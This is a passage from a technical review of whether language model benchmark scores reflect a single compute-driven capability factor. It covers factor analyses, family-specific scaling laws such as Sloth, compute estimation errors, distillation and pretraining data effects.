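where $w_k$ is how steeply the factor rises with size and $u_{mk}$ is the part that size does not explain. The factors then determine the scores as in ordinary factor analysis. Before fitting, he corrected each score $B$ for the guessing rate $c$ and put it on a log-odds scale, using $\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}$.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance, which is the variance the factors jointly explain. In the structured model, the largest factor accounted for 41%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size and is illusory once size is included.

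His other results point to a different cause. The structured model differs from the ordinary one in two ways, the log-odds scale and the size term, and he also fitted a version with only the log-odds scale:

| Scores | Size in the model | Shares of the largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

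The dominant factor had already split before size entered the model, and adding size left the shares almost unchanged. This is unsurprising because the structured model treats size as a cause of the factors and does not subtract its effect from them. All three large factors still rise with size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each. The model also allows the factors to correlate, so an even split can hide much common variation, as with Burnell and colleagues' three factors.

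Adding model size to the factor model worsened two measures of fit and improved a third. RMSEA, which measures how far the predicted correlations are from the real ones, rose slightly, and CFI fell from 0.984 to 0.978; lower is better for RMSEA and higher is better for CFI. With size included, the factor model must also account for how size relates to all 19 subtasks through only five factors. AIC, which weighs fit against the number of values to estimate, improved from 222,038 to 218,743. This improvement shows that knowing a model's size helps account for its scores, but it does not rule out a general ability.

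#### Predicting a held-out subtask

Kearns also tested whether his factors predict new tasks better than the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use. He left out one subtask at a time and estimated five factors, or five components, from the other 18. He related these to scores on the missing subtask using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

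The structured model had a lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The difference between the structured model and the components is not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$). About 70% of it comes from one subtask, "temporal sequences", and without that subtask the averages are 0.89 and 0.99. The test gives little reason to prefer either method, though both clearly beat parameter count.

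### Allowing for release date

Developers design new models to improve on old ones, so in a table that covers several years, later models will outscore earlier ones on almost every test. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and 19 of them had results on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, the competition-mathematics test MATH and the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

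He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, subtracted it, and analysed the residuals. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Removing the trend lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell to 77%.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on newer systems, using scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. The main sample covers 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, with one model at two reasoning settings counted twice. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Removing the date trend reduced that share to 59.6%.

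The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The drop was 24 points when Zhu kept one configuration per model. For the 58 configurations with known training compute, it was 16.5 points after removing date alone and 9.3 points after removing both date and compute.

Removing both release date and compute lowered the largest factor's share by less than removing release date alone. Zhu suggests that the two predictors overlap because later models are also larger. That would explain why removing compute adds little, but not why the drop shrank. Because a share is a ratio, the drop could shrink if removing compute took proportionately more from the smaller factors than from the largest, which may have happened here. With only 58 configurations, chance could also account for much of the difference.

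Later models have more compute, better data and better training methods, so removing the date trend also removes real progress, as Zhu acknowledges. If effective compute has grown steadily, release date roughly tracks it, and under the one-axis claim date and the first factor should correlate. The factor that remains after removing the date trend could still reflect scale, because developers often release small and large models at the same time. Kearns adjusts for size instead, so the remaining factor could still reflect release date, because models of equal size can be released years apart.

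### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer also divided the models by period and, for each period, analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval). The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a long chain of steps before answering.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
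| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets the figures as a rise and fall of the general factor. In his account, developers first followed one recipe, training larger models on more data, then began to specialise in reasoning, code and tool use.

The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. It is also close to what chance would produce. Four models yield at most three components, so even with four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average. In every group of models large enough for parallel analysis, he found exactly one significant factor.

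Krakauer's better evidence is the comparison between the two middle periods. On the five-benchmark set, with seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that this decline must reflect real differences in how developers built their models, because a general upward trend has little effect within a few months.

But a narrower range of general ability among the models would have the same effect. With five equally correlated benchmarks, shares of 92% and 77% correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. In the scale-plus-skill example, roughly halving the spread of the scale effect, from 3.0 to 1.6 times the spread of each skill, would produce this drop with no increase in specialisation. The first of these periods lasted thirteen months and the second six. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for strong models to score above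 the others.

Removing the first component from benchmark scores can leave negative correlations even if models don't specialise. If the component weights five tests about equally, removing it forces each model's leftover scores to add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. When the tests have similar leftover variance, this makes the average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative after he removed the first component. He takes this as a further sign of specialisation, with gains in one skill coming at the expense of another, but the average correlation was −0.24, close to what the removal alone would produce.

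Among the pairs that remained positive, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work differ somewhat. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable, falling from 0.92 in the earlier of the two middle periods to 0.13 in the later one.

### Shared training data and test preparation

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer notes that this could make their scores correlate even if no common mechanism links the skills. For that to happen, some models must learn more of the text than others, because data that every model learned equally well can't explain differences in their scores. The same text contains facts, arithmetic, code and ordinary conversation, so a model that learns more of it will improve on many tests at once. This is much like Thomson's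 account of human *g*, with pieces of text in place of mental elements.

In the Qwen1.5 family, whose models differ mainly in size, MMLU and HellaSwag scores are almost perfectly correlated, which fits this explanation. Scale therefore seems to raise both scores together, at least for skills that the training text covers. It may not have the same effect on skills the text leaves out.

Preparation for particular tests can also lower the correlations, because a model trained on questions like those in GSM8K tends to rank higher on that test than on other mathematics tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries to remove differences in preparation by giving every model a short round of reinforcement learning on a task before testing it. After this training, the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematical problems, agreed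 much more closely than before.

So some of what looks like a separate skill may be familiarity with a format, and related tests may have more in common than their raw scores suggest. But both of these tests cover mathematics, so the result does not show that mathematics has a common source with writing or using a computer, for example.

### One ability, or many improved together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, looks for what remains after the first component in a broader and newer collection of benchmarks. It uses the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single capability score. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. The benchmarks include video questions, computer use and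 games as well as mathematics and code.

The first component explains about half of the variance, well below the 80 or 90% in the older tables, probably because the tests are more varied. Its weight is positive on every benchmark listed. The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its weights are positive for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative for video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

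The method for filling in missing scores may have contributed to this pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the method will use their scores to fill its gaps, and the family will look more distinct than it is. Still, the pattern fits what Burnham describes as Anthropic's known priority of coding and other agentic work.

He uses the result to compare two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

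Both worlds can produce the same scores. In the deep world, model $m$'s score on test $j$ is $\lambda_j g_m + e_{mj}$, where $g_m$ is the model's single ability and $\lambda_j$ is how much the test depends on it. In a simple contingent world, developers have different budgets $b_m$ but all spend the same fraction $p_j$ on skill $j$. Scores rise in proportion to spending, so model $m$'s score on test $j$ is $p_j b_m + e_{mj}$. The two expressions have the same form, so they imply the same correlations and the same first component. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not help distinguish the two worlds.

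In the contingent world, a company that concentrates on agents should get better agents without a matching gain in mathematics, whereas in the deep world its mathematics would improve too. Burnham therefore counts the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but notes that training on such data might still improve other skills.

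AI systems have had both narrow and general capabilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early large language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham proposes checking whether scores on an unusual test, one that models haven't trained for, correlate with the general component. A high correlation would support the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for a model. He also suspects that tests attract attention when top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

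A controlled experiment would avoid both problems. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same compute, give one of them extra data for a single skill, and compare them on skills that the data doesn't cover. If the copy with extra data also did better on those skills, that would be evidence for the deep world. If it improved only on the skill it was given data for, that would be evidence for the contingent world.

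The answer affects what more compute can achieve. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally even in the contingent world, but only as long as growth and investment let developers pay for progress on every skill.

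## How families convert training compute into the factors

The one-axis claim depends on a relationship between compute and the capability factors that accounts for each family's efficiency. Four published scaling laws model some version of this relationship. They differ mainly in how much they let it vary by family, from a single curve for all families to a separate line for each family and factor.

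### One curve for every family

The simplest is the pooled curve in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, which David Owen wrote. It goes straight from compute to model $m$'s score on benchmark $j$:

$$B_{jm} \approx g_j + (1-g_j)\,\sigma(\alpha_j + \beta_j \log C_m).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-curve and $g_j$ is the score from guessing, which Owen's best versions set to zero or replace with a similar offset. Each benchmark has its own intercept $\alpha_j$ and slope $\beta_j$. Since there is no term for the family, two models with equal compute must have equal expected scores.

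The pooled curve's predictions of overall scores are off by 6 points on average, but the errors for some models are much larger. For example, OPT-66B and Yi-6B used similar compute, and a curve that passes midway between their MMLU scores misses each by about 18 points. However, the pooled curve can predict the score of the first model in a new family, while a formula with a separate constant for each family needs at least one score from the family to set the constant.

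### A separate line for every family and factor

Ruan and colleagues go from compute to the factors instead of to the scores. For a model in family $f$,

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f,$$

where $S_m$ lists the model's levels on the three principal components. The slope $\theta_f$ and the intercept $\nu_f$ are also lists of three numbers, so each family has six numbers of its own.

When they write that families "only vary in their efficiency" at converting compute into capabilities, "efficiency" means the whole step from compute to components, which takes six numbers per family rather than one. All families share the same loadings and the same weights for turning components into scores on new tasks, so they differ only in this step.

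The one-axis claim is much stricter. In the same notation it would require

$$S_m \approx \theta\,(\log C_m + \log A_f) + \nu,$$

with $\theta$ and $\nu$ common to all families, which leaves each family one free number, $A_f$, instead of six.

A straight-line fit on log compute explains more than 90% of the variance in the first component ($R^2 > 0.9$) within every family that has a controlled training recipe and comparable compute figures. These families include the multilingual BLOOM models and the StarCoder code models. For the second and third components, Ruan and colleagues claim only that the linear relation generally holds.

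An $R^2$ above 0.9 in a single small family is weak evidence that a component depends on compute. If the two were unrelated, a family of three models would still reach 0.9 about 20% of the time by chance, and a family of four about 5% of the time. The stronger evidence is that many families show the same pattern, which is hard to explain unless general capability rises with compute within a family. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow a line, regardless of its slope, so a family with a steep slope and one with a shallow slope can both have an $R^2$ of 0.99.

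The freedom also leaves little data for estimating each coefficient. With 21 families, the equation has 126 coefficients to estimate from at most 231 component scores (77 models times three components). The equation still assumes that all members of a family are equally well trained, which Ruan and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Shared slopes and separate intercepts

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, looked for something between these two extremes. Sloth stands for "skills scaling laws", and its skills are capability factors that the fitting procedure estimates together with the effect of scale. Model $m$'s level on skill $k$ is

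$$S_{mk} = a_{fk} + b_k \log N_m + c_k \log D_m + d_k \log N_m \log D_m,$$

where $N_m$ is the number of parameters and $D_m$ the number of training tokens. Only the intercept $a_{fk}$ depends on the family. It measures how efficiently the family produces skill $k$, and it absorbs everything the formula leaves out, such as data quality and post-training. The skills then determine the scores through shared loadings and an S-shaped curve.

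Two things are new here. Compute no longer appears, because parameters and tokens enter separately. The formula reduces to compute alone only if $b_k = c_k$ and $d_k = 0$. The last term also lets the effect of size depend on the amount of data. Collecting the terms in $\log N_m$ gives a slope of

$$b_k + d_k \log D_m,$$

so families can have different slopes as long as the difference comes from their token counts. Maia Polo and colleagues added this term after plotting scores on two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Scores barely rose with size in the Pythia family, which had little training data, and rose steeply in Qwen2, which had much more. What Sloth forbids is a difference in slope for any other reason. If two families used equal amounts of data, their lines must be parallel on every skill, and the less efficient one can never catch up by growing.

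With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 30 families, Sloth has 159 coefficients, compared with 396 for a compute-only formula that gives each family its own intercept on each benchmark.

#### Predicting a family's larger models

The test data cover 30 families, or 53 if base and instruction-tuned versions count separately, and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Maia Polo and colleagues took one family at a time, removed all but its smallest model from the fitting data, and predicted the scores of the larger ones. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned counterpart, and vice versa, so that the fit didn't use near-copies of the models being predicted. In a second round, they kept the family's two smallest models, the minimum needed to estimate a separate slope for the family.

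On average, Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that fitted parameters and tokens to each benchmark separately, without any skills. So modeling 12 benchmarks through a few skills did not reduce accuracy. Sloth was also often more accurate than the formulas that use compute alone.

The Yi-1.5 family, with models of 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, shows where the differences come from. The figures are average errors in percentage points over the six benchmarks of the first leaderboard. The versions with components use two components, and those with skills use two skills.

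| Method | Fitted with the 6B model | Fitted with the 6B and 9B models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, one curve for all families | 11.0 | – |
| Compute, own intercept | 2.3 | 6.5 (own slope too) |
| Compute to principal components, own intercept | 3.5 | 9.0 (own slope too) |
| Parameters and tokens, no skills, own intercept | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sloth, same intercept for all families, fixed S-curve | 9.4 | 6.5 |
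| Sloth, own intercept, fixed S-curve | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Sloth, own intercept, learned curve | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the family intercept, which cuts the compute-only error from 11.0 to 2.3 points. Replacing compute with parameters and tokens and using a more flexible curve lowers the error only to 1.8. Yi-1.5 is a poor test of replacing compute with parameters and tokens because all its models had the same amount of training data. Log compute and log parameters therefore differ by a constant, which the intercept absorbs.

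A family intercept can also make predictions worse. For one of the other test families, it raised the compute-only formula's error from 2.6 points with the common curve to 5.1. An intercept estimated from one small model reflects whatever is unusual about that model. On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with the same intercept for every family did nearly as well as the full version, so how much a family's efficiency matters depends on the benchmark.

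### Family efficiency as a random variable

A family with one published model has one set of scores for estimating its efficiency, and that model may just have had a good or bad result. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, whose authors include most of the Sloth team, handles this by treating efficiency as a random draw. The formula for the skills is the same as in Sloth, but each family's intercepts come from a common normal distribution:

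$$(a_{f1}, \dots, a_{fK}) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ has 1s on its diagonal, so one unit of a skill is one standard deviation of efficiency across families. The off-diagonal entries are the correlations between a family's efficiency at one skill and at another.

The effect is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average. In a simple version with normally distributed errors, the best estimate of a family's intercept is its models' average deviation from the common line, multiplied by

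$$\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of models in the family and $\sigma$ is the spread of individual models around their family's line. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a family with one model keeps 80% of its apparent advantage and a family with four keeps 94%.

The framework also models each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1. If the expected score is $\mu$, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\phi_j)$, where $\phi_j$ is a constant for the benchmark. Scores therefore vary most when the expected score is 50% and less as it approaches 0 or 1. The researchers can use the resulting likelihood to calculate standard errors for the coefficients and intervals for the predictions, neither of which Sloth provides.

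#### The skills and the family effects

The data cover 285 models from 170 families, where each fine-tuned version counts as its own family. The researchers tried between one and 12 skills and chose four, because the fit improved sharply up to three and levelled off after four. To give the skills a meaning, they tied each one to an anchor, a benchmark that depends on that skill alone:

- The mathematics skill, anchored on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, also has high loadings for GSM8K and MMLU.
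- The instruction-following skill, anchored on IFEval (which checks whether answers obey precise instructions), has a high loading for TruthfulQA.
- The common-sense skill, anchored on HellaSwag, covers ARC and Winogrande as well.
- The logic and language skill, anchored on BBH, also affects MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

A family's efficiency at logic has a correlation above 0.5 with its efficiency at mathematics and with its efficiency at common sense. Families that are good at producing one skill tend to be good at producing others. But the estimated correlations are only moderate to strong, and they would all be exactly 1 if a single number described a family's efficiency.

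Counting base models and their chat versions as separate families lowers some of the correlations. For example, Yi-1.5 and its chat version have the same pretraining, but the chat version is clearly better at following instructions and about equal on the other skills. The two families therefore differ in efficiency at one skill because of chat training. A sample of only base models might have higher correlations.

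#### Prediction intervals

To predict an unseen model's score, the researchers repeatedly draw a plausible set of coefficients and a plausible efficiency for the family given its smaller models, then simulate a score from them. The middle 95% of the simulated scores is the prediction interval. They tested this on models such as Qwen2-72B, Llama-3-70B and Yi-1.5-34B, with smaller members of the same families in the fitting data. Nearly all the intervals contained the real scores.

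Most of the intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, were wide. Scores on these two tests did not rise consistently with size. Most of the width came from the scatter of individual models around the fitted curve, and little from uncertainty about the curve, so collecting more families would not narrow the intervals much.

### Can the data distinguish equal slopes from unequal ones?

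Both later formulas assume that families respond to scale in the same way, apart from the effect of token counts. In the second round of Sloth's test, the formulas without this assumption did badly. Giving Yi-1.5 its own slopes raised the compute-only error from 2.3 to 6.5 points, even though the formula had an extra model to learn from. With its own slopes, Falcon had an error of 20.3 points, compared with 7.2 for the formula with parameters, tokens and shared slopes. Giving the principal components their own slopes led to errors of 44 to 46 points in the worst family.

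This doesn't show that the true slopes are equal. The distance from 6 to 34 billion parameters on a log scale is 4.3 times the distance from 6 to 9 billion. A line through the two small Yi-1.5 models therefore predicts

$$\hat B_{34} = B_{6} + 4.3\,(B_{9} - B_{6}).$$

If each small model's score is off its family's true line by a random 1 point, the prediction will be off by about 5.4 points. A shared slope avoids magnifying the error in this way, but it biases the prediction if the family's true slope is different. In this example, the shared slope still predicts better unless it is wrong by more than about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, an increase that raises Llama-2's MMLU score by 26 points. A forecaster with two small models could therefore do better by using a shared slope even if families' slopes differ considerably.

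Giving DeepSeek-Coder, a family of code models, its own slopes worked well. The error was 4.8 points with three principal components, compared with 11.4 for Sloth with three skills and a learned curve. But Sloth with a fixed S-curve and shared slopes had an error of 4.1, so the learned curve probably caused the larger error.

Model families are usually too small for a direct comparison of two families to detect anything but a very large difference. If two families have the same spacing as Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and scores scatter around each line by 2 points, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is 3.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. Fitting two lines to six models leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the slopes would have to differ by about 17 points per tenfold increase to be significant at the 5% level. If the faster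 family improved at Llama-2's rate, that rate would have to be roughly three times the other family's.

Pooling many families gives much more power to detect differences in slope. Fitting 21 intercepts and 21 slopes to 77 models leaves 35 degrees of freedom. With similar spacing and scatter, a test for variation in slope would detect it more than half the time if the slopes had a standard deviation of 3 points per tenfold increase in compute. A large table can therefore show that slopes differ even when it can't show which families have steep slopes and which have shallow ones.

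A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because the benchmark itself can produce unequal slopes. Pythia's scores on hard multiple-choice tests are close to guessing, so its line is flat whether or not the family uses compute well. Correcting for the guessing rate helps in principle, but near that rate a random error of one point is as large as the ability being measured. The capability index of Ho and colleagues avoids part of this problem by combining many tests, and the low slope they found for one of the three Llama generations hints at real differences.

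*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* lists family-specific slopes as future work, and suggests that base models and their post-trained versions may gain differently from extra parameters or tokens. The natural method would be to draw each family's slopes from a common distribution too, so that the slopes of families with little data stay near the average. The existing table has little data for estimating these slopes. It has 285 models in 170 families, so at least 55 families must have only one model, and a single model provides no information about a slope.

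### Parameters and tokens as separate inputs

A developer can spend the same training compute on a small model with a lot of data or a large model with little data. A formula that uses only compute treats the two models as equally capable. If they aren't, how much this weakens the one-axis claim depends on whether the difference is the same for every skill.

If doubling the parameters helped every skill twice as much as doubling the tokens, a single axis would still describe the models' capabilities. That axis would weight parameters twice as heavily as tokens, so it would differ from training compute, but correcting compute for the ratio of tokens to parameters would recover it. If mathematics instead depends more on tokens and common sense more on parameters, moving compute from tokens to parameters makes a model worse at mathematics and better at common sense. A single number can't describe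 that change, even for models from one developer with one recipe.

The estimates in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* suggest this more damaging possibility. The table gives the effect of each input, with standard errors in brackets. The optimal model sizes derived from these estimates imply that the units are billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, so the parameter column gives the effect at 1 trillion tokens and the token column gives the effect at 1 billion parameters.

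| Skill | Log parameters | Log tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.05) |

If a skill depended only on compute, the first two numbers in its row, for parameters and tokens, would be equal, and the third, for their interaction, would be zero. If we treat the estimates as independent, the gap between parameters and tokens is 3.4 standard errors for mathematics and 4.6 for common sense, in opposite directions. For instruction following, the interaction is 4.5 standard errors from zero. Of the four skills, only logic is consistent with dependence on compute alone.

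The interaction makes instruction following look less responsive to scale than it is. Its token coefficient rises from 0.32 at 1 billion parameters to 0.98 at 70 billion, which is higher than the corresponding coefficient for mathematics.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, as does training a 28-billion-parameter model from the same family on 1 trillion. By these coefficients, the larger model would be 0.54 units lower in mathematics and 0.60 lower in instruction following, but 0.74 higher in common sense and 0.27 higher in logic. One unit is a standard deviation of efficiency between families, so these differences are comparable to the effect of switching developer.

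#### Two studies, opposite answers

Sloth's skills scale differently from these. In the version with three skills, the one Maia Polo and colleagues call reasoning covers the mathematics tests, BBH, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR. It depends mainly on model size and only slightly on training tokens. Their knowledge skill covers ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. It depends strongly on both size and tokens, and is the most sensitive of the three to scale overall. Instruction following also depends on both, but instruction tuning changes it more than either does. This skill blends into the others when only two skills are used, and loses its clear meaning when four are used.

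Both studies used their coefficients to work out the best way to spend a given amount of compute on each skill. For a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP, the answers are:

| Skill | Maia Polo and colleagues | *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or mathematics | 0.93B parameters, 0.18T tokens | 0.07B parameters, 2.39T tokens |
| Knowledge or common sense | 0.16B parameters, 1.04T tokens | 1.12B parameters, 0.15T tokens |
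| Instruction following | 0.16B parameters, 1.04T tokens | 0.26B parameters, 0.63T tokens |

For the first two rows, the two studies give opposite recommendations, even though the second extends the first one's data and uses the same inputs. Most of these optima are also at the edge of the range that the researchers allowed, which means they would shift even further toward one input if the range were wider. These recommendations are not a sound basis for building a model.

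The definitions of the skills explain part of the difference. Sloth's reasoning skill combines mathematics with the BBH tests, and in the later study BBH depends more on parameters. This doesn't explain the second row, where both skills are based on HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande.

Another likely reason is that the two studies estimate the effect of training tokens from different comparisons. If all the models in a family were trained on the same number of tokens, the token term in Sloth's formula is constant for that family, and the free intercept absorbs it. Sloth can therefore estimate the separate effect of tokens only from families whose members had different amounts of data, and there are fewer of those. The later study assumes that a family's efficiency is unrelated to its token count, so it can also compare families with each other. That uses much more of the data but may attribute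 the effects of other improvements to tokens. For example, Yi-6B was trained on many more tokens than OPT-66B, but its developers probably also prepared their data better.

This confounding would exaggerate the effect of tokens in the later study, which fits the row for mathematics, but it would not explain why that study finds parameters so important for common sense. That finding has some outside support from Roberts and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, who found that knowledge questions favour more parameters and reasoning tasks favour more data.

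Both studies find that skills respond differently to parameters and tokens, which is evidence against the one-axis claim. But their results differ on which skill needs which input, so this evidence is weaker than it looks from the small standard errors. Controlled training runs that vary parameters and tokens independently would settle the question better than a leaderboard.

The distinction also affects the lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted against compute for each family. The three Llama-2 models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger ones used more compute only because they had more parameters. The slope for that family therefore measures the effect of size, even though the horizontal axis is in FLOP. If Meta had instead trained the 7-billion-parameter model on ten times the tokens, the line would predict the same improvement on every component as it does for a tenfold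 increase in parameters. The later study's estimates imply that mathematics would improve more than the line predicts, and common sense less.

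## What lies behind a family's efficiency

A family's intercept is whatever remains of its scores once the fit has accounted for scale, so everything that the compute estimate leaves out ends up in it. Suppose that a model's level on one factor, measured from that of an average family, is really

$$S_m = \theta \log C_m + q_f + t_f + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $q_f$ is the effect of the family's data and training methods and $t_f$ is the effect of preparing for the tests. Suppose also that the true compute is $h_f$ times the published estimate. A fit against the estimate then gives the family an intercept of

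$$\nu_f = q_f + t_f + \theta \log h_f.$$

Only $q_f$ is efficiency in the ordinary sense. The scores alone don't determine how an intercept divides into the three terms, so the evidence has to come from experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

### Errors in the compute estimate

The formula $6ND$ omits some of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The omission is at most about 16% of total compute for Llama-2 7B and about 8% for the 70B model. At Llama-2's rate of 26 MMLU points per tenfold increase in compute, even a 16% error corresponds to less than 2 points.

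A wrong token count causes a larger error. If a developer trained on its data twice but published only the number of distinct tokens, the compute estimate would be half the true figure. At Llama-2's rate of improvement, the family would then look about 8 points better on MMLU than other families with the same estimated compute. Such an error changes only the family's intercept if it is proportionally the same for every model, but it also changes the slope if it varies with model size.

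### Distillation and hidden compute

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers also use large models to generate synthetic training text, as Microsoft did for its Phi models. In both cases, the student's $6ND$ does not include the teacher's compute.

The teacher's work can take much more compute than the student's own training. A teacher uses about two operations per parameter to process or generate a token, and training the student on that token takes six per student parameter. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, the teacher therefore uses $140/6$, or about 23, times the student's training compute. Counting this would move the student 1.4 orders of magnitude to the right on the compute axis, more than the gap between Llama-2 7B and 70B, and would still leave out the compute used to train the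 teacher.

Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. A developer that already has a teacher can reasonably leave that compute out. A forecaster predicting the next frontier model's capabilities needs to include it, because the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from. A compute multiplier measured on distilled models may therefore not be achievable at the frontier.

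Distillation can also distort a family's slope. Google used distillation to train the 2B and 9B models in its Gemma 2 family, but not the 27B model. Only the two small models have hidden compute, which flattens the line through all three and makes the family seem to gain less from scale than it does.

### Pretraining data

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with one architecture, 88 on each of six datasets. Some of the datasets were entirely program code and others had none. The researchers then paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different data, and compared their losses (average errors in predicting the next token), each on its own kind of text. The losses followed

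$$L_1 - E_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa},$$

where $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the losses that would remain however large the models became. In logarithms this is a straight line. The exponent $\kappa$ compares how fast the two losses fall with scale, and $K$ compares their levels. Across all pairs of datasets, $\kappa$ was between 0.88 and 1.13, while $K$ ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. The fits also extrapolated well to models with 20 times the compute.

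At least where families differ only in data, this gives some support to formulas such as Sloth's, in which families have separate intercepts but share their slopes. But $K$ is not a measure of efficiency. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so a model with a lower loss on a different dataset isn't necessarily better.

The same power law implies that the best split of compute between parameters and tokens is the same for every dataset, which was roughly true of the six datasets. This fits poorly with the leaderboard estimates in which mathematics benefits more from tokens and common sense more from parameters, although those estimates concern test scores rather than loss on training text.

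Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests of models on text unlike their training data pose a harder problem for the one-axis claim. Models trained on web text with little code kept improving on web text, but their gains on code diminished. The fitted curves for loss on code level off well above the loss that models trained on code can reach. If the extrapolation is right, no multiplier would be large enough for the web-text models to match the code-trained models on code.

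Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied more of the training setup. They plotted models' loss on one dataset or benchmark against their loss on another, then changed one part of the setup, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new models fell on the same line as the old ones. Using over 6,000 checkpoints (models saved at various stages of training), they found that changing the data moved the line substantially. Even removing duplicates from a dataset shifted it slightly. Replacing Llama's transformer architecture with Mamba's very different design made little difference, and changing model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost none.

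These results suggest dividing efficiency into two stages. In the first, compute lowers the training loss, and a better architecture may reach a given loss with less compute. In the second, the training loss translates into results on particular tests, and data matters most. A single multiplier describes an improvement confined to the first stage, because two models with the same data and the same training loss will do about equally well on every test. Better data can also change the second stage, which raises scores on some tests more than on others.

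As an example, the table gives Mayilvahanan and colleagues' test losses for three Llama models. Each has 417 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens, so their training compute is the same. Lower losses are better.

| Training data | HellaSwag | PIQA (physical common sense) | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
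| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

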